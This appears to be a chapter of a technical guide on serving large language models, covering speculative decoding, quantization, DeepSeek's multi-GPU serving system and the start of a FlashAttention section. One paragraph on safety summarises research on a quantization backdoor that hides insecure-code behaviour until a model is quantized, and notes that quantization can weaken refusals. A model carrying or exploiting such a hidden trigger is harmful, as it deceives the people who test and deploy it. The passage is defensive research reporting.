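Even with a full batch, a GPU has to read all of a model's weights to give each user one token, which takes 21 milliseconds for the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section. Speculative decoding can get several tokens out of each reading, and quantization shrinks the weights so there is less to read. Speculative decoding leaves the probabilities of the model's answers unchanged, but quantization changes the model's numbers, so engineers have to measure its effect on the answers.

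### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google developed speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). Both teams noticed that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In the Python phrase "for i in range(len(arr)):", even a tiny model will predict most of the tokens correctly.

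A small, fast draft model therefore writes the next few tokens one by one. The large model, called the target, then processes all of them in a single pass, as it would a short prompt, and computes its own probabilities at every position. Reading the weights takes most of the time in that pass, so checking a few tokens takes about as long as producing one.

The engine accepts draft tokens from left to right until the first rejection. In an example from vLLM's *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (2026), the draft is "sunny and warm outside". The target accepts "sunny" and "and" but replaces "warm" with "clear", and the engine discards "outside" because it followed the rejected word. This one pass produces three tokens. If the target accepts the whole draft, the pass also produces the next token, so a four-token draft yields between one and five tokens.

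### Why the answers keep the same probabilities

Let p(x) be the target's probability for a token and q(x) the draft model's. The engine accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

and after a rejection it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The target model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but the draft model gives 0.9 and 0.1. Because the draft model proposes "yes" too often, the engine accepts it only two times in three (0.6/0.9). That produces "yes" in 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of all cases, which matches the target's probability. The engine always accepts a drafted "no", which happens in another 0.1 of cases. In the remaining 0.3, it rejects a "yes" and replaces it with "no", because "no" is the only token the draft model proposes too rarely. The total for "no" is 0.1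 + 0.3 = 0.4, which also matches the target.

The replacement rule matters because, if the engine drew again from the target's own probabilities after a rejection, "yes" would come up in 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 of cases instead of 0.6. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the rule gives the correct probabilities for any vocabulary. A token x gets min(p(x), q(x)) from accepted drafts and p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) from replacements. These add up to p(x), so a poor draft model slows the service without making the answers worse.

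Chen and colleagues add that this holds "within hardware numerics", because GPU rounding varies slightly with the number of tokens processed together. In their experiments, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, scored 47.0 percent on a programming test with speculative decoding and 45.1 percent without it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that answer lengths changed with speculative decoding even at temperature zero, but they also changed without it when the batch size changed. The guarantee also requires the exact acceptance rule, so it doesn't cover methods such as Medusa that accept drafts more loosely to gain speed.

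### How many tokens each pass produces

Let a be the chance that the target accepts a draft token, and g the number of tokens in the draft. Every pass produces at least one token. It produces a second if the target accepts the first draft token, which has probability a, and a third if it accepts the first two, with probability a². Assuming that a is the same at every position, the expected number is

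1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives about 3.4 tokens per pass. If drafting each token takes 5 percent as long as a full pass, the whole round takes 1.2 times as long as a full pass, and the speed-up is 3.4/1.2, or about 2.8. A lone user of the H100 in the first section would then get about 134 tokens per second instead of 48.

Longer drafts soon stop helping. With eight tokens the speed-up is 3.1 times, and with sixteen it falls to 2.7, because the target model rarely accepts the last few. vLLM's tests on AMD GPUs show the same pattern with Google's Gemma 4 26B on school math problems. Going from 7 to 15 draft tokens raised the output per pass from 5.1 tokens to 5.9 but cut the throughput gain from 2.7 times to 2.1.

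A better draft model isn't always worth using either. Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter translation model by 3.4 times with a draft model of 77 million parameters. A draft model ten times as large raised the acceptance rate from 75 to 82 percent, but the speed-up fell to 1.7 times. The draft model also takes up memory. One that is 5 percent the size of the 70-gigabyte target needs 3.5 gigabytes, which would leave the H100 with room for 9 conversations of 2,000 tokens instead of 15, even before counting the draft model's own KV cache, which can be large. When Liu and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with one of 0.6 billion, the cache per token grew by 77 percent.

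### Drafts that use the target's own work

A separate draft model has to process the conversation from scratch, although the target model has already done so. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reuses the target's work. During each pass, it records the target's internal representations from an early, a middle and a late layer and compresses them into one list of numbers. A single-layer transformer drafter combines this list with the latest token to predict the next one. The target has not yet processed the later draft tokens, so for those the drafter uses its own previous output instead. Earlier versions of EAGLE became less accurate as these substitutes accumulated. EAGLE-3 therefore also feeds the drafter its own output during training, and its acceptance rate stays almost constant along the draft.

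Li and colleagues report speed-ups of 3.0 to 6.5 times for single requests, but their baseline was a basic implementation in a Hugging Face library. Llama 3.1 8B ran 4.4 times faster than that baseline on a set of conversations. In SGLang, which is already fast, the same model sped up 2.4 times, from 158 to 373 tokens per second.

In multi-token prediction (MTP), the developer builds the drafter into the model, so an operator doesn't need a separate one. DeepSeek trained V3's MTP module together with the rest of the network. Alibaba uses MTP in a live service for merchants, according to *RTP-LLM* (2026). Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times with GLM-4.5-Air on hard science questions. They think the gain would have been larger if the public weights had included more than the first MTP module. That module learned mainly to predict one token ahead. When the engine used it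 repeatedly, acceptance fell from 92 percent for the first draft token to 68 percent for the second and 38 percent for the third.

The n-gram method drafts tokens without a neural network. It finds where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and proposes whatever followed them. It usually does worse than EAGLE, but it can do better when most of the answer is copied from the prompt, as when someone asks for a small change to a long program. Liu and colleagues found speed-ups up to twice EAGLE's on such requests.

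### Why large batches reduce the gain

Speculative decoding relies on idle arithmetic capacity, which batching also uses up. The H100 in the first section can process about 295 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the limit. With four draft tokens, each user adds five tokens to a pass, so 59 users reach that limit. Beyond it, a rejected token adds as much time as an accepted one. In the example above, the target model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it produces, so a GPU with no spare arithmetic capacity would produce about a third fewer tokens than with ordinary decoding, even if drafting took no time.

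Most early tests used a batch of one, which hides this. The table compares results from production engines at different batch sizes. It includes vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026), which presents a version of EAGLE that handles long prompts and unfamiliar instructions better, and *AgentSpec* (2026), which tested coding agents.

| Source | Model and task | Drafter | Small batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
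| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, math problems | EAGLE | 1.73× at 1 | 1.21× at 128 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, conversation | EAGLE-3 | 1.81× at 2 | 1.38× at 64 |
| vLLM | Kimi K2.6, coding | EAGLE 3.1 | 2.03× at 1 | 1.66× at 16 |
| *AgentSpec* | Coding agents | EAGLE-3 | over 2.5× at 1 | slower than no drafting above 32 |

The gain shrinks in every row, but the point where it disappears varies. Liu and colleagues still saw a benefit in most configurations at 128 requests, whereas in *AgentSpec* the benefit was gone at about a quarter of that number. The tests differ in models, drafters and traffic, so an operator can't take the break-even point from someone else's benchmark. The Berkeley group's project page, SpecDecode-Bench, advises against expecting the threefold or fourfold gains that people often cite from single-request tests.

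### Checking only the promising tokens

Engineers used to choose one draft length for a whole deployment, which was too short when traffic was light or too long when it was heavy. DSpark, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), adjusts at every step how many tokens to check.

DSpark's drafter predicts all positions at once, so a long draft takes little more time than a short one. But if both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, a drafter that fills each position separately may write "of problem". DSpark therefore adds a small final step that goes from left to right and adjusts the scores at each position according to the token just chosen.

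The drafter also estimates the chance that the target will accept each token if it has accepted those before it. Multiplying these chances up to a given token gives the probability that the token will be accepted. If the estimates for three tokens are 90, 80 and 50 percent, their probabilities of being accepted are 90, 72 and 36 percent. The engine ranks the draft tokens of all users together by this probability, so the fifth token of a predictable answer may rank above the first token of an unpredictable one. It then uses a table of how long passes of different sizes take on that hardware to choose the number of tokens to check that gives the highest expected output per second.

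vLLM's *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (2026) reports a test of this on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. The target accepted the first of seven draft tokens more than 70 percent of the time and the last less than 10 percent. Adaptive checking beat ordinary decoding all the way up to 256 simultaneous requests. In live traffic, Cheng and colleagues found that users of DeepSeek-V4-Flash got their tokens 60 to 85 percent faster at the same total throughput, and users of V4-Pro 57 to 78 percent faster. These are DeepSeek's own measurements of its own system. They are also gains over its earlier MTP setup, so the improvement over plain decoding was probably larger.

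The method has spread quickly. vLLM's 2026 announcements of support for Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open both list DSpark among the features available on release day. But the method adds a training job. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trains the drafter in a separate stage with the main model frozen, then keeps training the drafter as the main model changes, because a drafter that imitates an outdated version of the main model loses accuracy.

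### How quantization works

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores each number as a small integer, with one scale factor per group. To quantize a row of five weights to 8 bits, an engineer can divide the largest absolute value by 127 to get the scale, then round each weight to the nearest multiple of it. For 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the divisor is 7. In the table, the scale is 0.01 for 8 bits and about 0.18 for 4 bits.

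| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.423 | −1.270 | 0.078 | 0.951 | −0.316 |
| 8-bit integers | 42 | −127 | 8 | 95 | −32 |
| Restored from 8 bits | 0.42 | −1.27 | 0.08 | 0.95 | −0.32 |
| 4-bit integers | 2 | −7 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Restored from 4 bits | 0.36 | −1.27 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.36 |

The 8-bit errors are tiny. At 4 bits the smallest weight disappears, and others are off by up to 15 percent.

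One unusually large weight makes the rounding error much worse. If the second weight were −12.7, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1.8. Three of the other four weights would then round to zero, and 0.951 would round up to 1.8. Engineers limit the damage by giving each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group. Storing one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights raises the size of a 4-bit format to 4.25 bits per weight.

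At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 70, not counting the scales. The H100 can read it in about 10 milliseconds instead of 21, and the free memory holds 68 conversations of 2,000 tokens instead of 15.

### Weights, activations and the cache

Weights are the easiest part to quantize because they don't change during inference, so an engineer can round them once and test the result. Storing only the weights in 4 bits speeds up decode. It does little for prefill, which is compute-bound, because the GPU typically converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

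To do the arithmetic in low precision, the engine must also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. These depend on the prompt, so the engine has to round them while the model runs. They also contain the worst outliers. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that a few positions in the activations of large models regularly hold values far bigger than the rest. Its method keeps those positions in 16 bits and does more than 99.9 percent of the multiplications in 8 bits.

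The KV cache can also be stored at lower precision. Using 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the number of tokens that fit in the same memory. The DSpark test in vLLM used an 8-bit cache. The model rereads these rounded keys and values for every later token, so rounding errors can affect many tokens in a long conversation.

Some developers now prepare their models for 4-bit weights during training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights as it learns, so the other weights can adjust to the rounding errors. OpenAI did this in the final stages of training gpt-oss. It stored the mixture-of-experts weights, more than 90 percent of the total, at 4.25 bits each, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Moonshot AI also trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4-bit expert weights. It reported about twice the generation speed and published all its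 benchmark scores at that precision, so the scores apply to the version operators run.

### What low precision costs in accuracy

In 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that 8-bit or even 4-bit weights came with "little to no performance penalty". Later measurements support this fairly well for 8-bit weights, but 4-bit results depend on the task.

In *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?*, Kurtic and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. They found essentially no loss of accuracy with an 8-bit floating-point format, a loss of 1 to 3 percent with 8-bit integers, and surprisingly good results with 4-bit weights. Several of them worked at Neural Magic, which sold software for running compressed models and so had a commercial interest in the finding.

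*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested whether lower precision harms long reasoning, where one wrong token early on can derail thousands of later ones. It covered models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on competition math, science and programming problems. Accuracy held up with 8-bit weights and activations, and with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Lower precision than that carried a serious risk of errors, especially for smaller models and harder problems. The quantized models didn't write longer answers, so extra tokens didn't cancel out the savings per token.

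On long prompts, however, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, found an average drop of 0.8 percent at 8 bits but drops of up to 59 percent on some tasks at 4 bits. The model mattered as much as the number of bits. With the same 4-bit method on the same task, Qwen2.5 72B was barely affected, while Llama 3.1 70B lost 32 percent. A benchmark with short prompts probably wouldn't have shown this, which is a good reason to test a quantized model on prompts as long as the ones its users send.

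### Effects on safety behavior

There is less evidence on safety, and it is mixed. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared original and compressed models on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 4-bit models did about as well as the originals, but the 3-bit models did markedly worse. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested more directly whether models still refuse harmful requests, and found that common quantization methods could weaken refusals. The paper also proposed a repair method, which gave its developers some reason to emphasize the problem. Accuracy tests can't replace safety tests, because a model can keep its scores on ordinary tasks and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

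An attacker can also use rounding to hide bad behavior in a model. In the 4-bit example above, every weight between about 0.27 and 0.45 becomes the same integer. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They then trained the bad behavior out of the full-precision version while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same integer as before. The full-precision model looked harmless, but the bad behavior returned when a user quantized it. A company that quantizes a downloaded model therefore needs to repeat its safety tests on the quantized version.

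## DeepSeek's serving system: one model spread across many GPUs

With 8-bit weights, a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, as does R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture. At 8 bits, each model's weights take up 671 gigabytes, but a server with eight of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that DeepSeek uses holds only 640. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, which DeepSeek published in early 2025, describes how the company serves both models. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, reproduces that account with its own introduction in *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

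### Why the model needs so many users

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of 58 of its 61 layers, 256 small networks, called experts, replace one large feed-forward network (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert, the shared expert, processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, which makes the model cheap to run for one person. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a server with a consumer GPU, costing about $10,000, can run the whole model at almost 20 tokens per second.

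Serving many people efficiently is harder because they share fewer of the weights. In the first section, about 295 users of a 70-billion-parameter model could share one reading of the weights before arithmetic became the limit. In V3, each expert gets one token in 32 on average, so a decode pass would need about 9,400 simultaneous conversations to give each expert an average of 295 tokens.

Small batches also lose much of the benefit of using few parameters per token. As Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, different tokens need different experts, so the GPUs read more weights as the batch grows. If the router chose experts at random, 32 tokens would use 64 percent of a layer's experts and 128 tokens would use 98 percent. With 128 tokens, the GPUs would read almost the entire model in each pass, yet the average expert would process only four tokens.

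### Three ways to divide the work

Engineers can divide a model's work among GPUs in several ways. The table covers the three that matter most here. Its definitions follow those used in the simulator from *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (Forys, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs have to send each other |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial results, which they add up twice per layer |
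| Data parallelism | A complete copy of the weights | Nothing, since each GPU serves its own requests |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token, sent to the GPUs with its experts, and the results, sent back |

Tensor parallelism makes each answer faster because all the GPUs read their slices at the same time, but they have to communicate in every layer. Data parallelism avoids this communication but stores the same weights many times. With expert parallelism, no GPU needs all the experts, and each expert can receive tokens from every user in the group, but almost every token has to be sent to another GPU. If 32 GPUs hold equal shares of the experts, on average 31 out of every 32 experts the router picks will be on a different GPU from the token.

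DeepSeek combines the last two methods. Each GPU has its own copy of the attention weights, serves its own users and stores their KV caches. DeepSeek spreads the experts across the whole group of GPUs.

### Compressed attention

V3 shrinks the KV cache with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers. The model learns the compression during training, and the engine stores only the short list, which has 512 numbers per layer, plus a 64-number key that records the token's position. At 16 bits each, one token needs

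(512 + 64) numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

or about 70 kilobytes. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Qwen2.5 72B, both of which already let several heads share keys and values. If V3 stored separate keys and values for each of its 128 heads, it would need about 4 megabytes per token.

The smaller cache helps make the large batches possible. In DeepSeek's live service, conversations averaged 4,989 tokens in the cache during decode. At that length, 9,400 conversations would need about 3.3 terabytes of cache, the entire memory of 41 GPUs. With a cache like Llama 405B's, they would need about 300 GPUs for the cache alone.

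Compression also explains why DeepSeek uses data parallelism for attention. Tensor parallelism normally gives each GPU the cache for some of the heads. In V3, all heads use the same compressed list, so each GPU would have to keep a full copy of it, according to vLLM.

### Different layouts for prefill and decode

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between GPUs. A prefill group has 32 GPUs in four servers, and a decode group has 144 GPUs in 18 servers. In both groups, DeepSeek adds 32 duplicate experts to the 256 in each layer. Each prefill GPU therefore holds nine of these experts per layer and a copy of the shared one, or about 26 gigabytes of expert weights over all layers. Each decode GPU holds two per layer and the shared one, or about 8 gigabytes.

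Prefill doesn't need the wider layout. A few long prompts already contain thousands of tokens, enough to keep the experts busy, so spreading the experts further would mainly add communication. In decode, each conversation contributes only one token per pass, so a larger group helps by combining tokens from more conversations. It also leaves each GPU with fewer weights to read and more memory for caches. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) found the same pattern when it simulated 144 GPUs divided into groups of different sizes.

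The best group size isn't obvious in advance, even to the model's developer. The technical report of December 2024 describes decode groups of 320 GPUs with one expert on each, but by late February DeepSeek was using groups of 144.

### Overlapping communication with computation

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the network limits decode speed. Suppose each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. A token's representation has about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. The total is

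32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

per layer, which takes 121 microseconds on a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

DeepSeek splits each batch in two because the GPUs would be idle for much of the time if they waited for every transfer. While one half is in transit, the GPUs compute attention or run the experts for the other half, and then the halves switch. Transferring two halves of 32 tokens each still takes 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds over 61 layers, so no user could receive more than about 67 tokens per second even if computation took no time. With the 900-gigabyte links in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the same calculation gives a theoretical limit of about 1,200 tokens per second.

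DeepSeek also designed the model to limit network traffic. The router can send each token to experts on at most four servers. During prefill, the token crosses the network once to each of those servers, and the faster links inside the server carry it to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

The gain from overlap depends on batch size. The SGLang team tested it while rebuilding DeepSeek's system on H100s (LMSYS, *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). Overlap raised prefill throughput by 27 to 35 percent. Decode throughput rose about 25 percent with 256 tokens per GPU but fell 27 percent with 32, because the half-batches were too small to use the GPU well.

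### Balancing the load

In each layer, the whole group has to wait for its slowest GPU. Some experts are used much more than others, so the GPUs that hold them would delay the rest of the group. The 32 duplicates are copies of the busiest experts. DeepSeek counts how often the router chooses each expert in live traffic and updates the set of duplicates regularly, for example every ten minutes.

DeepSeek also has to balance users' requests across GPUs, since each GPU computes attention only for the requests assigned to it. During prefill, DeepSeek tries to give every GPU the same number of prompt tokens and a similar amount of attention work. During decode, it evens out the number of requests on each GPU and the memory their caches occupy.

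In the SGLang team's tests, balancing the experts multiplied throughput by 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode. Those figures are probably optimistic for a live service, because the team chose which experts to duplicate using statistics that matched the test data, and real traffic changes. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that GPU loads can still be uneven and adds two balancing methods, one of which solves a small optimization problem to decide how many tokens each copy of an expert should receive.

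### Moving the cache between machines

Running prefill and decode on separate machines keeps a long prompt from delaying other people's answers and lets engineers choose a different layout for each phase, but the KV cache then has to move between machines. In SGLang's version, the decode server first reserves memory for the request. The prefill server then processes the prompt and sends the cache over the network, and the decode server continues from there.

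Ojewale (2026), in *NetKV*, calculates how long it takes to transfer the roughly 40-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B. If four prefill GPUs each send a quarter of the cache to a matching decode GPU, each link carries 10 gigabytes. At 25 gigabits (3.1 gigabytes) per second, the transfer takes 3.2 seconds, and decoding can't begin until it finishes. V3's cache for the same prompt is about 9 gigabytes, and a single 400-gigabit-per-second link like those between DeepSeek's servers could carry it in about 0.2 seconds.

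The systems that established this design handle the transfer differently. DistServe, from Zhong and colleagues, places the two phases in the same server when possible, because links are fastest there. Splitwise sends each layer's cache while the prefill machine computes the next layer. Mooncake, which Moonshot AI built for its Kimi chatbot, also keeps caches in main memory and on solid-state drives across the cluster so later requests can reuse them.

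### When separation doesn't pay

Separation can fail badly without a fast path for the cache. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which the two phases ran on different GPUs in one server. A server that mixed the phases finished the load in seconds. With separation, even 30 short requests were unfinished after more than six minutes, and the system repeatedly moved data out to main memory. Long prompts did cause interference on the mixed server, making the slowest gaps between tokens 4.9 times as long, but separation caused much worse delays in this test.

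Even with a suitable network, the benefit of separating prefill from decode depends on the traffic. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Buzz*, simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations and found that separation helped most with large models and with prompts much longer than the answers. The best ratio of prefill GPUs to decode GPUs also varied. For R1, a ratio of 3.5 worked well with a loose latency target but poorly with a strict one, while 0.5 did the opposite. *Beyond the Buzz* warns against separating by default. This warning is more persuasive than a recommendation to buy more equipment would be, because Mitra and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for such systems.

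Forys and colleagues found a less regular pattern in their simulations. On existing GPUs with a fixed hourly budget, separation raised throughput for seven of eight models when prompts were 100 times as long as answers, for all eight when answers were 100 times as long as prompts, but for only four when the lengths were equal. On hypothetical custom chips, it helped only when prompts were longer than answers. The two studies disagree about traffic with long answers, so neither can replace a test on an operator's own requests.

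A strict limit on time to first token (TTFT) can make it impractical to run prompt processing and decoding on separate machines. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) estimates that separating them would cut the cost of one service by 35 to 46 percent with a TTFT limit of 500 milliseconds, but that moving the cache would take too long with a limit of 100 milliseconds or less. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps both phases on the same machines and limits how many GPUs accept prompts at once, so the others can decode at full speed. In replays of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, this earned more revenue than common scheduling rules.

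### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek published figures for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. V3 and R1 together received 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. Of the input tokens, 56.3 percent were already in a cache on disk. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, with a peak of 278. At night, DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. Each prefill server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and each decode server produced about 14,800 output tokens per second.

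Nobody outside the company can check these numbers, but they are consistent with each other. At those rates, the day's input would occupy about 95 servers around the clock and the output about 131, which adds up to almost exactly the reported average. Without the cache, DeepSeek would have needed about 218 servers for prefill instead of 95, assuming it processed all the input from scratch at the same speed.

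DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, so the day cost

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

For revenue, it applied R1's prices to every token.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input found in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

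DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545 percent of the cost. Companies usually state profit margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 84.5 percent.

The real margin was much lower because DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the stated margin as what the company could achieve if it fully monetized its services. DeepSeek didn't publish its actual revenue. The stated cost covers only GPU rental, not staff or model training.

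DeepSeek traded speed for low cost, so users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, about the speed of the $10,000 machine that Zhao and colleagues mention. By May 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's own service was no longer the cheapest for its latency.

### The reproduction on 96 H100s

DeepSeek released several of the system's components as open source, including DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts, and a load balancer. In May 2025 the SGLang team published its reproduction of the system through LMSYS, a research organization that supports SGLang. The team used 12 servers from Atlas Cloud with eight H100s each. With 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens or produced 22,300 output tokens per second. That output rate was about five times that of a setup based on tensor parallelism.

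The team also compared its results with performance data that DeepSeek had published separately. Prefill was 20 percent slower than DeepSeek's, or about 6 percent slower when the team simulated a perfectly balanced load. Decode, at half DeepSeek's scale, was 6.6 percent slower in a test that imitated the effects of multi-token prediction. These comparisons support DeepSeek's claim that its design is efficient, but they don't confirm the figures from its live service.

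The team tested each phase alone and assumed that the other phase would always keep up. Users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token and then received about ten tokens per second, half the speed of DeepSeek's service. The headline cost of $0.20 per million output tokens corresponds to about $2 per GPU per hour for the decode servers alone, so it leaves out prefill.

Others have since improved on these results. vLLM reports 2,200 tokens per second per GPU on the newer H200, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 4.8 times the H100's decode throughput on NVIDIA's GB200.

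### Serving large open models in 2026

Operators no longer have to assemble such a system from separate parts. NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates serving engines across many machines. It sends each request to a machine that already has the beginning of the prompt in its cache, and it can move caches to cheaper storage. NVIDIA's *Running DeepSeek-R1 Disaggregated with WideEP on H100s* gives a ready-made configuration for 64 GPUs, half for prefill and half for decode. The open-source llm-d routes requests in a similar way within Kubernetes, the most common software for managing programs across a cluster, balancing how much of the prompt each machine has cached against how busy it is.

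According to Ojewale, neither system accounts for network congestion when choosing a decode machine. In one example, a nearby machine has half of a long prompt in its cache and a more distant one has 90 percent. The distant machine gets the rest of the cache in 0.4 seconds and the nearby one in 2 seconds, but congestion can narrow that gap. In simulations, a scheduler that accounted for the network cut average TTFT by up to 17.6 percent compared with one that used only caches and load.

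Some designs now also split decode, running attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform pairs its GPUs with Groq chips that run the feed-forward networks during decode. Forys and colleagues found that splitting prefill, decode, attention and feed-forward work four ways could raise throughput on custom chips. It brought no consistent benefit on existing GPUs because the groups ended up with nearly identical hardware.

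New models still need a lot of tuning after release. When DeepSeek V4 came out in 2026, AMD's engineers improved SGLang's performance on their chips more than a hundredfold within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) found that no single configuration suited short prompts, long prompts, fast answers and heavy traffic alike, so operators need several for the same model.

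### What operators need to know

Running a system like this takes knowledge of GPU programming, networks, scheduling and the model's architecture, and a problem in one often shows up in another. The SGLang team gives several examples. Dividing one of V3's layers among 32 GPUs leaves slices 576 numbers wide, but GPUs work best with multiples of 128, so this reasonable-looking layout runs slowly. DeepEP needs one mode for prefill and another for decode, and the decode mode crashes if a batch outgrows the memory reserved for it. During prefill, the program that gives the GPU its instructions can get stuck waiting for a transfer. To keep the GPU busy, engineers had to submit the next computation before starting the transfer.

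An operator also has to forecast traffic, because the right ratio of prefill to decode machines depends on the lengths of prompts and answers. A team can start from a ready-made configuration, but it has to work out for itself what to change when users begin sending longer documents.

Few engineers can practice at this scale. One prefill group and one decode group in DeepSeek's layout need 176 GPUs, which would cost about $8,400 per day at $2 per GPU per hour. The SGLang team relied on a cluster from Atlas Cloud and help from engineers at NVIDIA, LinkedIn and other projects. The team also released a tool that records which experts a small deployment uses and simulates the load on a much larger one, so engineers can study that part of the problem without renting the full cluster.

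## FlashAttention and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip: fitting software to hardware

The calculations in earlier sections assumed that software can use nearly all of a chip's rated speed. In practice, engineers only get close to that speed with kernels written for that chip. Some parts of a new chip are faster than the old chip's by a wider margin than others, so a kernel that kept the old chip busy may leave much of the new one idle, or not run on it at all.

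### Memory levels on a GPU

An H100 has 132 processors, called streaming multiprocessors, each with a small amount of its own memory. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lists four levels of memory. The smaller levels are faster and closer to the arithmetic circuits.

| Level | Size | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 kilobytes per processor | not listed |
| Shared memory | 228 kilobytes per processor | 31 terabytes per second over the whole GPU |
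| L2 cache | 50 megabytes for the whole GPU | 12 terabytes per second |
| Main memory (HBM) | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes per second |

A kernel copies its inputs from main memory into shared memory and registers, does its arithmetic there, and writes the result back. If the next kernel needs that result, it has to read it from main memory. Engineers avoid these round trips by fusing several operations into one kernel, but this only works if the intermediate results fit in shared memory and registers.

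### Why ordinary attention is slow

The intermediate results of attention don't fit in a GPU's shared memory. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, one attention head compares each of 8,192 queries with each of 8,192 keys, which gives 67 million scores. At 16 bits each, the scores take up 134 megabytes, but an H100 has only about 31 megabytes of shared memory in total. The inputs are much smaller, since the head's queries, keys and values take up about 2 megabytes each at 128 numbers per token.

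A simple implementation uses three kernels. The first computes the scores and writes them to main memory, the second reads them, applies softmax and writes the resulting proportions back, and the third reads the proportions to average the values. The GPU therefore moves 134 megabytes four times for every head. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads per layer, so these transfers would take an H100 about 10 milliseconds per layer, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

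This is mainly a problem in prefill. A decode pass has one new query per conversation, so each head needs only one row of scores, which takes 16 kilobytes.

### Tiling and the running softmax

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to compute attention without ever storing the whole score matrix. It does all the steps in one kernel, which loads a block of queries into on-chip memory, then brings in the keys and values one block at a time. For each block, the kernel computes a small tile of scores, uses it immediately and discards it. A tile of 128 queries by 128 keys takes only 32 kilobytes at 16 bits per score.

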